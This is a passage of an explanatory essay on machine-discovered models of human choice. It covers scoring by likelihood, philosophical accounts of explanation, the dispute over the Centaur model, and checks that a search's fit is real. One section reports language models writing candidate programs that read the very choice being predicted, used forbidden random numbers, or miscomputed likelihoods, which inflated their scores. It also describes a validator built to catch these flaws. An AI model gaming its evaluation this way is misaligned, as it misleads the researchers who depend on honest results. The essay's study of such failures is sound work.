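# When a machine-discovered model of human behavior counts as an explanatory theory

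## Discovered models of behavior and how their fit is scored

A discovered model of behavior is a rule that predicts what people will choose and whose form was found by an automated search over many candidates. For most of the history of psychology and economics, researchers wrote models of behavior by hand. Examples include prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk, and the Rescorla–Wagner model, which describes how a learner's expectations shift after each reward. In the 2020s, computer searches began to find rules that predict the same behavior better. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, found programs that beat the best hand-written models of a classic reward-learning task in each of three species.

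A predictor maps a situation to a probability for each possible response, without claiming why people respond that way. An explanatory theory also states what produces the behavior, and therefore what would happen if conditions changed. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) point out that prospect theory both provides formulas for predicting which of two lotteries people will prefer and gives reasons for the preference, such as a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. Every discovered model is a predictor, but showing that it is also a theory takes more work, starting with the data and how the model is scored.

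### The data

The oldest data used in this research are choices between gambles, such as a sure $40 or a 50% chance of $100. Each problem can be described by a short list of amounts and probabilities, so a model is a function from those numbers to the probability of choosing each gamble. Neural networks, including those of Peterson and colleagues in 2021, have predicted these choices well.

In reward-learning experiments the person makes the same choice over and over and has to learn from the results. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, analyze one such dataset in which people press one of four keys, see between 1 and 100 points, and press again, while the payoffs change over time. What someone does on trial 50 depends on the 49 trials before it, so the input to the model is a history. Kwon, Seo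 and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, write this down in a form that covers most discovered models:

P(choice | history) = f(history; θ)

Here f is the form of the rule, which everyone shares, and θ is a set of numbers, such as a learning rate, that differs from person to person. The search looks for f, while ordinary statistical fitting finds θ.

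A third source is choice between products that experts have rated, a task small enough to work through by hand. In the version used in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), a person sees two fictitious products, A and B, and four experts who each approve (1) or disapprove (0) of each product. The person says which product is better, and does this 96 times with different ratings. Each expert has a known validity, which is the probability that the product they approve is better when they approve only one of the two. The validities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

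### Three rules for one choice

Suppose the most reliable expert approves only A and the other three approve only B. Ordered from the highest-validity expert to the lowest, the ratings are A = [1, 0, 0, 0] and B = [0, 1, 1, 1].

Psychologists have long had three hand-written rules for such a choice. Take-the-best goes through the experts from most to least valid, stops at the first one whose ratings differ, and follows that expert. Here it stops at the first expert and picks A. Tallying ignores validity and counts approvals, so it picks B, which has three approvals to A's one. The weighted sum adds up the validities of the approving experts, which gives 0.9 for A and 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 for B, so it also picks B.

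Binz and colleagues write all three as the same few lines of code with different weights:

| Rule | Weights on the four experts | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | A |
| Tallying | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | B |
| Weighted sum | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | B |

The halving weights reproduce take-the-best because the later experts together can never outweigh an earlier one.

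B is the better bet, though not by much. If the experts err independently and neither product starts out as the favorite, the odds on B are (0.8/0.2 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.6/0.4) to (0.9/0.1), or 14 to 9, a probability of about 61 percent.

None of the three rules is yet a predictor in the sense above, because real people do not give the same answer every time and these rules always do. The usual repair is a softmax rule, which turns scores into probabilities. For two options it is

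P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of B − score of A)))

The inverse temperature, β, sets how closely choices follow the scores. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. The weighted sum gives a score difference of 1.2, so the probability of choosing B is 0.77 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 2.

Softmax treats errors as more likely when the options are close. People also slip for reasons that have nothing to do with the options, such as a wandering mind or the wrong key, and a lapse rate ε covers those. On a fraction ε of trials the person chooses at random, so that

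P(B) = (1 − ε) × softmax probability + ε/2

With β = 2, a lapse rate of 0.1 lowers the probability of B from 0.92 to 0.88. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, an automated system that attaches both a softmax and a lapse rate to every candidate theory.

The noise rule changes what a model predicts. Take-the-best with the halving weights gives A a lead of 0.125, so at β = 2 it predicts that people choose A 56 percent of the time. A version that scored only the deciding expert, 1 against 0, would implement the same strategy under the same name, but at the same β it would predict 88 percent.

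### The forms a discovered model takes

The most compact form is an equation. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, had people inspect 100 phones from a factory, one at a time, and state after each one how likely the next was to work. Their search returned this rule for the change in a person's expectation Q, where r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one:

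change in Q = 0.11 r − 0.24 Q²

(The left-hand side is printed as the next value of Q, but the resting point derived from the formula makes sense only if it is the change in Q.) The Rescorla–Wagner model multiplies the difference r − Q by a learning rate, so good news never lowers an expectation, whereas it can under the discovered equation. For example, if someone expects 0.8 and then sees a working phone, their expectation changes by 0.11 − 0.24 × 0.64, or about −0.04. The equation accounted for only 20 percent of the variance in the first study, compared with 14 percent when the search was limited to the Rescorla–Wagner term.

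A short program can keep several running quantities in memory or reset one when a condition holds, which is awkward to express in a single equation. The programs of Kasenberg and colleagues take the previous choice, the previous reward and a memory state, and return a probability for each possible next choice and an updated memory. They are written in ordinary Python, with variable names such as "learning rate".

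A small neural network consists of weights rather than readable lines of code. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fit networks of one to four units. Each unit is a single number that the network carries from one trial to the next and updates. With so few units, a researcher can plot how each number changes after a rewarded or unrewarded trial. The networks are still far more flexible than hand-written models. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a typical hand-written model has 2 to 10 parameters.

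The largest kind of discovered model is a language model fine-tuned on records of human choices, such as the one in *Centaur* (2024). It takes a task description in ordinary words, whereas conventional models of risky choice take numbers, and it can predict behavior in an experiment without first training on a large dataset from that experiment. Nobody can read its rule from its weights as they could from a program's code.

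A method can combine these forms. The one in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* first fits a recurrent network to people's choices and then extracts short equations that describe what the network does.

### The search loop

Nearly all of these searches repeat the same cycle. The procedure generates candidate rules, fits each rule's parameters to the data, scores each rule, and uses the best ones to generate the next candidates.

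In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025), a language model gets a description of the task, some participants' data and a code template, and writes three candidate models as Python functions. An ordinary optimizer fits each one to a second group of participants, starting from 20 random points to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. The score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures misfit and adds a penalty for every parameter, so lower is better. The best model so far goes into the next prompt, and after ten rounds the best one overall is tested on a third group of participants. On the product task, the winning program had one discount parameter that could turn it into take-the-best, tallying or the weighted sum. Its average BIC was 39.4, against 52.0 for the best hand-written model, which needs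 four parameters to cover the same range.

The methods differ mostly in how they produce candidates and in how many. Kwon and colleagues generate 200 per run. Kasenberg and colleagues let a language model edit existing programs for up to 100,000 steps. Binz and colleagues give the language model a list of the choices that its current program predicts worse than Centaur does, and ask it to repair the program. LaFollette and colleagues use no language model. They supply a library of possible terms, and a regression discards most of them. The cycle is less visible when the model is a neural network, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once. The explicit comparison is then between networks of different sizes.

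### Likelihood, held-out data and the noise ceiling

The score is usually based on likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the choices people actually made. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 to a person's three choices, the likelihood is their product, 0.432, compared with 0.125 for a coin flip.

The product of many probabilities is tiny, so researchers instead add their logarithms or take their geometric average, which Kasenberg and colleagues call the normalized likelihood. For the three choices it is the cube root of 0.432, about 0.76, and for the coin it is 0.5. This scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A single choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 lowers the sum of logarithms as much as about twenty choices to which it gave 0.8.

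Fitting by maximum likelihood means picking the parameter values that make this number as large as possible. If someone faces the A-or-B problem above ten times and picks B eight times, a model fits best when it gives B a probability of 0.8. The weighted sum with no lapses does this when β is about 1.16.

A high likelihood on the data used to set a model's parameters is weak evidence for the model, because it can get there by memorizing. Suppose a person answers ten product problems twice and gives the same answer to eight of them the second time. One model stores the first answers and gives each a probability of 0.99. Another gives the same answers a probability of 0.8. The memorizing model scores higher on the first pass, 0.99 to 0.80, but lower on the second, 0.39 to 0.61, which is also below the 0.5 that a coin flip would score. The second pass is held-out data, meaning observations used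 only to score the model and not to fit it.

Which data to hold out depends on the claim being tested. Kwon and colleagues fit each person's parameters on the first half of the trials and score the model on the second half. They also set aside a fifth of the participants until the search is over. For gambles, Reichman and colleagues describe holding out whole problems, so that the model is tested on pairs of lotteries that were not in its training set.

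Even a perfect model would not score 1, because people answer the same question differently at different times. The best score any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. If a person asked the same question repeatedly says B 80 percent of the time, the best a model can do is give B a probability of 0.8, and its long-run normalized likelihood is then 0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or about 0.61. For a person who says B 99 percent of the time, the ceiling is about 0.95. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without its ceiling, since 0.61 can be the best possible result in one experiment and a poor one in another.

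Estimating the noise ceiling directly requires repeated questions, which product tasks can include. Reward-learning tasks mostly can't, because the history before each choice is almost never the same twice. Researchers then use a very flexible predictor's score as a stand-in for the ceiling. Rmus and colleagues use Centaur to approximate how much of the behavior can be explained at all, and Binz and colleagues use it as the reference when they describe their programs as predicting "at noise ceiling". I'd call such a score a lower bound on the ceiling.

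 A better predictor may always turn up, and the true ceiling lies at or above the best score anyone has reached so far.

Models that fit nearly as well as possible tend to have similar scores. On the product task, the best program of Binz and colleagues scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, another measure of misfit that includes a penalty for parameters, where lower is better. Across the five reward-learning datasets of Kasenberg and colleagues, the best-fitting programs and generic neural networks differed by an average of 0.05 percentage points of normalized likelihood. Different models can also make the same prediction. In the example above, with no lapses, the weighted sum with β = 2 and tallying with β = 1.2 both give B a probability of 0.917, so no number of answers to that one problem will separate them. When two models predict equally well, their fit can't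 show which of them, if either, is a theory.

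## What an explanation adds to a prediction, and the dispute over Centaur

Two rules can make the same predictions on every trial of an experiment but different predictions about what people would do if the experiment changed. Take-the-best and the fixed-weight rule that mimics it, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, predict the same choice in every problem as long as the experts' validities stay the same. If the experimenter announces that the first expert's validity is really 0.55, not 0.9, a person using take-the-best would consult the expert with validity 0.8 first. In a problem where the first expert approves only A and the others approve only B, that person would switch from A to B, while the fixed-weight rule would still predict A.

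Philosophers of science have several accounts of what makes a rule explanatory, and each implies a different test.

### Accounts of explanation

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim describe an explanation as a logical argument. Its premises must be testable and true, include at least one general law and the particular circumstances, and together entail the event. By this standard, "people follow the most valid expert whose ratings differ" would explain a choice of A if it held without exception, but human choices are too noisy for that. Hempel later allowed statistical laws, as long as they make the event highly probable. A rule that gives A a probability of 0.56 therefore can't explain a single choice of A, though it can explain why A's share of 1,000 independent choices lies between 52 and 60 percent, since the rule makes that about 99 percent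 likely.

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction had the same structure. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) retell the classic counterexample. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the height explains the shadow. Similarly, in a learning task, a person's last choice often predicts the next one well, but the two may be alike only because the person expects more from that option.

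Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science gives understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in the 1980s, arguing that a good theory derives many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument. He also wanted the patterns to be stringent, meaning that they limit what one can put into them. Otherwise "people do whatever they most want to do" would unify all of psychology, because one can always fill in the wants afterward. A discovered model does well on this account if the same form covers several tasks and there is behavior it could not fit.

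Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it. Carl Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), says an explanation should identify a system's parts, what each part does and how the parts work together. In take-the-best, the parts would be the steps of looking up the best expert, comparing that expert's two ratings and stopping if they differ. A weighted sum with halving weights makes the same choices without any stopping, so choices alone can't support the claim that people follow these steps. Other measurements could, such as how many ratings a person looks at. If the ratings in the example above are under covers, someone who searches and stops will lift two covers, while someone who adds up all the ratings will lift eight.

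Cognitive scientists describe this difference using the levels of analysis in David Marr's *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how a brain or machine carries them out. In the product task, the problem is to find the product that is more likely to be better. Searching until the ratings differ and adding up weights are two algorithms for solving it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can match people at the computational level while using quite different algorithms.

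In James Woodward's account, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), an explanation shows how an outcome depends on its causes, and therefore what would have happened if those causes had been different. It does not have to list the parts involved. The dependence must hold under at least some interventions, which are changes that affect the outcome only through the cause in question. Announcing a new validity for the first expert is one such intervention. If people really use take-the-best, the fixed-weight rule will mispredict their choices after the announcement.

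Henk de Regt (2017) adds that a theory must be intelligible to the scientists who use it, meaning that they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Anyone who knows take-the-best can tell at once that the fourth expert's rating makes no difference when the first expert has a preference. Nobody can see such consequences from the weights of a large network.

The economist Milton Friedman argued instead, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), that the test of a theory is whether its predictions about things not yet observed come true, and that the realism of its assumptions doesn't matter. For example, a model that treats expert billiard players as if they solved equations predicts their shots well, even though they don't solve any. Popov (2023) sets an even stricter standard for theories of memory, requiring them to make precise predictions for individual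 people in any new memory task without being refitted to that task.

Milton Friedman and Woodward disagree less than they seem to. If the new observations include experiments that change the validities, the instructions or the payoffs, a theory has to answer Woodward's questions to pass Friedman's test. Much of the argument over Centaur therefore depends on which predictions one asks for.

### What Centaur predicts and what its authors claim

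Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The training data, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each person's session is a text that gives the instructions and then what the person saw and did on every trial. Training adjusted a set of added weights, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number, to raise the probability the model assigned to the choices people made. The procedure does not specify how memory, learning or preference works.

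The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on those participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for a set of hand-written models and 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning. These correspond to normalized likelihoods of about 0.64, 0.57 and 0.56. Centaur beat the hand-written models in all but one experiment.

The comparison favors Centaur more than it appears to. Binz and colleagues fit each rival model with one set of parameters for everyone in an experiment, whereas researchers usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Some of the rival models were also not theories. In the digit-span task, where people repeat back a string of digits, the rival model described in the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture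 human cognition* is a table of how likely each response is, given the correct one, so outperforming it is little evidence about theories of memory.

Centaur also predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments. Its training data included a two-stage choice task with a story about spaceships, and on a version about magic carpets it scored 0.51, against 0.61 for a hand-written model (lower is better). When a third slot machine was added to a two-machine task, Centaur scored 0.42. A hand-written model with parameters carried over from the two-machine task scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 of random guessing. On logic questions, which were deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and plain Llama scored 1.92.

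Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behavior in any experiment expressible in words, and they present such a model as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. In the supplement, they score Centaur against twelve criteria that the cognitive scientist Allen Newell set for a unified theory, and judge that it meets nine. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an announcement from Marcel Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, credits Centaur with both transparent explanation and reliable prediction. Binz was more modest in an interview with The New York Times (2025), where he agreed that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and hoped that it could serve as a benchmark for new theories.

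### The objections and their tests

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could recall up to 256, according to a Science news article that Kritik Bakis reprinted as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Centaur could also be made to give reaction times of 1 millisecond.

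The digit result is more damaging than the reaction times. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, so Centaur was trained on data from people doing this kind of task. But the digits stay in Centaur's input, and nothing in the network makes them less available over time. Any limit on its memory has to come from imitating people, and the imitation evidently doesn't extend to strings this long. The reaction times are weaker evidence because Centaur produces text, and the 1 millisecond was presumably a number in that text.

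In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the model has not undergone severe tests and lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition. They add that even if Centaur behaved like a person under such tests, it would offer no clear theoretical insight. Bowers compares this to an analog and a digital clock, which can show the same time while working differently inside.

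In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur proposes no mechanism. They contrast it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-running computer models of the mind that specify memories and processing steps. Those models rule out some behavior, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, or people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur, they argue, could reproduce either, because its training can pick up nearly any statistical regularity. They note that it has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. Fine-tuning adjusted only about ten per choice, though that still allows a great deal of freedom.

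Binz and colleagues report a check on non-human behavior. It draws on a study in which people watched economic games and predicted human players' moves more accurately than those of an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur also predicted the humans better, with 64 percent accuracy against 35 percent for the agent, so the trained model doesn't predict all behavior equally well. But this doesn't test Orr and colleagues' claim that the same training on records of impossible people would have produced an equally good model of them. Testing that claim would require running the training on invented behavior, and restrictiveness would quantify the result.

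Part of the dispute over Newell's criteria is about what they mean. The supplement counts Centaur as operating in real time because a simulated session of one task takes about 30 minutes, compared with 20 for a person. Orr and colleagues reply that the simulation's speed depends on the hardware. They want a theory to specify how long a mental step, such as holding back a response, takes.

Namazova and colleagues distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from their real history and generating a whole sequence of choices from scratch. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 trials, and machine 1 pays better through trial 50 and machine 2 pays better after that. The player picks machine 1 up to trial 55 and machine 2 from then on. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is used to generate the whole sequence,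 it will not switch machines when the payoffs change, because it depends only on the previous choice.

When Centaur played this game on its own, it switched only weakly after the change. In some runs it stayed with the same machine to the end, and in others it wavered around 50 percent. Plain Llama was worse at prediction but produced a more typical switch. The reference data came from a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner, so the comparison is less informative about people.

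Namazova and colleagues directly disagree with the original paper about the horizon task, in which participants make either one or six free choices between two options and explore more when they have six. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the task and found that its average score was equivalent to people's (54.1 points against 52.8) and its level of exploration was similar. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur picked the better option over the trials, and found neither the effect of the longer horizon nor the improvement that people show. The scores are compatible with both papers, because averages can match even when choices across trials differ, but the findings on exploration are harder to reconcile.

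Centaur made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test from outside its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. A hand-written model beat Centaur at both predicting and generating behavior.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered versions of the four tasks it predicts best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. They then scored Centaur on how well it predicted the original participants' choices. It still beat the hand-written models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained. It scored best when the text was intact.

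Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions. Deleting the instructions can't show that by itself, since the descriptions of the trials still reveal much of the task. The test that adds an order to answer J is flawed because the transcript after the order shows a person who keeps pressing other keys, and a sensible observer would infer that this person is ignoring it. A better test would let Centaur generate its own choices, starting with the first trial, and compare them with the choices of people given the same order.

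Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had raised a related worry, that the history of past choices might carry most of the accuracy. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and then stripped the text in stages across 27 experiments, measuring how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

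retention = (ln k − misfit with stripped text) / (ln k − misfit with full text)

Misfit is the average negative log-likelihood, and k is the number of possible responses, so random guessing has a misfit of ln k. With two options, a rise in misfit from 0.44 to 0.48 gives a retention of 0.84, which was the average without instructions. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the stimuli and outcomes with vague phrases such as "some points", average retention fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With the choice history alone, it was −0.26.

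So these models do use what the participants saw. But the result comes from models of at most 14 billion parameters, and a model may do badly on vague phrases partly because its training text contained none. The result also supports one part of Liu and Ding's case, because if instructions contribute little to a model's predictions, there is little reason to trust the model about the effect of new instructions.

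Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that results from four tasks did not refute the broader research program but did shift the burden of proof.

### Centaur as an instrument

Oh and Gobet propose using such models as instruments, not as theories. The models would estimate how predictable behavior is and show, choice by choice, where an existing theory falls short. Oh and Gobet grant that the models specify no mechanism and explain nothing about how a choice comes about.

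Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur this way on the product task. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, to explain participants' choices. One explanation was that people count approvals and use the most valid expert to break ties. Expressed as a formal model, this explanation scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, far worse than Centaur. The researchers then inspected choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer approvals, which a more valid expert had approved.

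Under a strict tie-break rule, such choices can only be errors. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of tallying and take-the-best, and the new model fit about as well as Centaur. For example, suppose the first expert approves only A, the third and fourth approve only B, and the second approves neither. Tallying puts B ahead by 1, while take-the-best with halving weights puts A ahead by 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The average favors A once take-the-best has more than about 62 percent of the weight.

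Centaur supplied a set of problem cases but contributed no concept to this model. Researchers worked out what the cases had in common. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) takes the approach further by searching for theories using only Centaur's simulated choices. The theories it found can generalize to people.

Oh and Gobet trust their models' estimates of the noise ceiling for the kinds of experiments in Psych-101, but call them unvalidated for other kinds. Even for experiments like those in Psych-101, if Centaur predicts behavior better than a theory does, that shows only that the theory has missed some regularity. There might be a flaw in the theory's account of preference, or the theory might have left out a habit of pressing the same key twice.

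### Whether an explanation needs a mechanism

Orr and colleagues treat mechanism as the basis of theory in cognition, which rules Centaur out by definition. That requirement is too strong for explanation in general. The Rescorla–Wagner model doesn't describe the parts of a mind either. In the model, expectations change in proportion to surprise, which is enough to work out what happens if an experimenter doubles the reward or withdraws it. Craver would still want a description of the parts, but on Woodward's account the equation already explains something, provided that expectations do change this way when someone changes the reward.

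So the lack of a mechanism rules out only one kind of explanation, but Centaur also does poorly on the other kinds. A researcher can ask it almost any what-if question by editing the text. Some of the answers are right, such as those about magic carpets and a third slot machine, but others are badly wrong, such as those about long strings of digits. Nobody can tell in advance which answers will be right, because the model comes with no statement of what people's choices depend on. For the same reason, it isn't intelligible in de Regt's sense. It covers many experiments, but if its training could have fit almost anything, it lacks the stringency that Kitcher required.

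Centaur has a mixed record even by Milton Friedman's standard, which judges a theory by its predictions. Its predictions for new participants are excellent, but the card-sorting and digit results are failures of prediction. Although hand-written models also fail outside their own tasks, these failures count against Centaur because it was presented as covering any experiment that can be put into words. Critics can make this objection even if they are wrong about mechanism.

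The defenders' argument is weakest where it infers a shared process from a good fit. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about the two-stage choice task without training them on it. Some fit people's choices almost as well as Centaur, and the difference was not statistically significant. If quite different systems fit equally well, we can't conclude from the fit that any of them works like a person. Da Pelo and colleagues call this inference the ascription fallacy.

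It is also easy to mistake a short, readable program for a description of a mental process. The weighted average of tallying and take-the-best could mean that people combine the two strategies within each choice, or that they use one on some trials and the other on the rest. Readable code makes a possible mechanism easy to state, but researchers still have to test it.

### Conditions to check

Posner and colleagues note that philosophers have not agreed on a single account of explanation. The accounts still overlap enough to give a list of conditions for a discovered model to count as an explanation, provided its fit is real.

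| Condition | Where it comes from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule states what choices depend on | Hempel and Oppenheim, Woodward | Give someone the written rule and its fitted parameters, and see whether they can work out its prediction for a new problem |
| The rule excludes some behavior | Kitcher; Orr and colleagues' objection | Fit the rule to invented choices, which it should fit badly |
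| The predictions survive a change in the causes | Woodward, Craver, Milton Friedman | Write down a prediction, change the validities, instructions or payoffs, and collect new choices |
| The rule generates the behavior unaided | Namazova and colleagues' tests | Let it produce whole sequences and look for the pattern that the task measures |
| The same form works in more than one task | Michael Friedman, Kitcher | Apply it to a second task without adding terms |
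| People can see what follows from the rule | de Regt | Ask someone to say, without calculating, which way a given change will move choices |

A claim about mechanism needs further evidence about the steps, such as which ratings people uncover and in what order. Shah and colleagues also recommend removing different components from a model and comparing the resulting versions to find out which components the behavior requires. They argue that a good fit by a single model shows at most that a mechanism is possible. Without such evidence, a rule that passes every check in the table explains how choices depend on the situation, but not how the mind gets from one to the other.

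## Checking that the fit is real and not a product of the search

A discovered model can explain behavior only if it predicts behavior as well as its score suggests. A search over thousands of programs can reach a high score through a bug in the scoring, through luck, or by using a formula from the language model's training data. Even without these problems, the search can select the wrong rule when the data are too noisy to identify the right one.

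### Programs that use the answer

To score a program, researchers give it the record of a whole session, including the choices it is supposed to predict. Only the program's code determines which entries it uses. Suppose it adds a bonus to the value of whichever option the person picked on the current trial and then applies the softmax. If there are two otherwise equal options and the bonus times β is 3, the program gives the actual choice a probability of 0.95 on every trial, whatever the person does. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem, because the program is given those choices too.

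The search of Kwon and colleagues produced a program of this kind, with the bonus labeled "optimism bias". Their system, DisCo, therefore tests each candidate before fitting it. The component that does this, the Validator, enforces four rules:

- The same data and parameters must always give the same predictions, so a program can't draw random numbers.
- The probability of a choice must not depend on that choice.
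- Predictions must not depend on later trials. The Validator corrupts the data that follow a randomly selected trial and confirms that the prediction for that trial stays the same.
- A program must not use negative positions in a list. In Python, position −1 is the last entry, so a program that looks up the previous choice on the first trial gets the final choice of the session.

A program that uses random numbers gets a different score each time it runs, so a search that keeps the best scores will keep runs that scored well by chance.

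Kwon and colleagues measured the Validator's effect using the two-step task. In this task, a first choice leads probabilistically to one of two second choices, and only the second choice can earn a reward. They ran the search with and without the Validator, and with and without the Cleaner, which removes redundant parameters. The search started from either a model-free learner, which repeats choices that were rewarded, or a hybrid that also plans ahead. Each row averages five runs of 200 candidates, scored on held-out participants.

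| Start | Safeguards | BIC (mean ± SD) | Accepted candidates that gave varying predictions | Accepted candidates that used the current choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Both | 221.2 ± 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Model-free | Validator only | 218.1 ± 3.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Model-free | Cleaner only | 199.4 ± 38.1 | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Model-free | Neither | 158.4 ± 65.5 | 17.8% | 2.5% |
| Hybrid | Both | 221.3 ± 2.8 | 0% | 0% |
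| Hybrid | Validator only | 222.3 ± 4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid | Cleaner only | 195.1 ± 33.3 | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Hybrid | Neither | 224.5 ± 3.5 | 6.7% | 2.1% |

The model-free search with no safeguards had by far the best BIC scores (lower is better). Its five runs scored 208, 37, 210, 194 and 143. Each person makes 200 choices in the half of the session used for scoring, so a BIC of 37 requires a normalized likelihood of at least 0.91. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models found with both safeguards reached about 0.60. A score far better than any other on the same task, or scores that vary widely between runs of the same search, are good reasons to look for a leak.

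Kwon and colleagues credit the Cleaner with keeping the search stable, but their results suggest that the Validator did this. The standard deviation stayed below 5 whenever the Validator was on, with or without the Cleaner, and exceeded 30 in three of the four conditions where it was off. The exception was the hybrid start with neither safeguard, where scores didn't drop at all. This could be chance, since each condition had only five runs. The violation rates cover all accepted candidates, not just the winners, so they don't prove that the lowest scores came from programs that broke the rules. Kwon and colleagues say only that violations may have lowered the scores.

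DisCo's prompt forbids random numbers and any use of the current choice. The language model used both anyway, so tests are still needed for anything the prompt forbids.

In GeCCo, the pipeline of Rmus and colleagues, the language model writes both the candidate model and the code that computes its likelihood, so errors in that code can also inflate the score. If a program gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.7, which sum to more than 1, its score improves whichever one the person picks. Kwon and colleagues ran GeCCo and DisCo on a planning, a learning and a memory task, with the same language model, the same starting models and 200 candidates per run. DisCo's final model was valid in all five runs on each task, and GeCCo's in three of five. Of the roughly 1,000 candidates GeCCo generated per task, 69 to 149 used the choice they were predicting as an input, and 11 to 51 miscomputed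 the likelihood.

The comparison of scores is less firm than the validity counts because, unlike them, it depends on how one splits the data. On the memory task, where people say whether they have seen a word before, GeCCo's valid models had an average BIC of 838 on the second half of each session, far worse than the 69 that guessing would score on those 50 answers (lower is better). The models shifted their threshold for saying yes according to the person's previous answers, which matched the first half closely but failed on the second. When Kwon and colleagues fit and scored the models on the whole session, GeCCo scored better on the memory task, with 77 against 90, and the two systems were level on the other tasks.

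A program can pass all four rules and still be muddled, so someone still has to read the code. For example, the best program that DisCo found from an empty starting model uses one list of two numbers as the values of the two second-stage states on one line and as the values of the two actions on another. Having the program generate choices by itself also helps, because a leaking program then has no recorded answer to copy.

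### The luckiest of many candidates

Suppose a search produces K candidates that are all exactly as good as the best hand-written model. On any finite set of choices, some will look better than it and some worse. If the errors are independent and normal with standard error σ, the winner's lead is below zσ only when all K leads are, which has probability Φ(z)^K, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The average lead of the winner is therefore

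expected lead = σ × ∫ z K φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

where φ is the normal density. The integral is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

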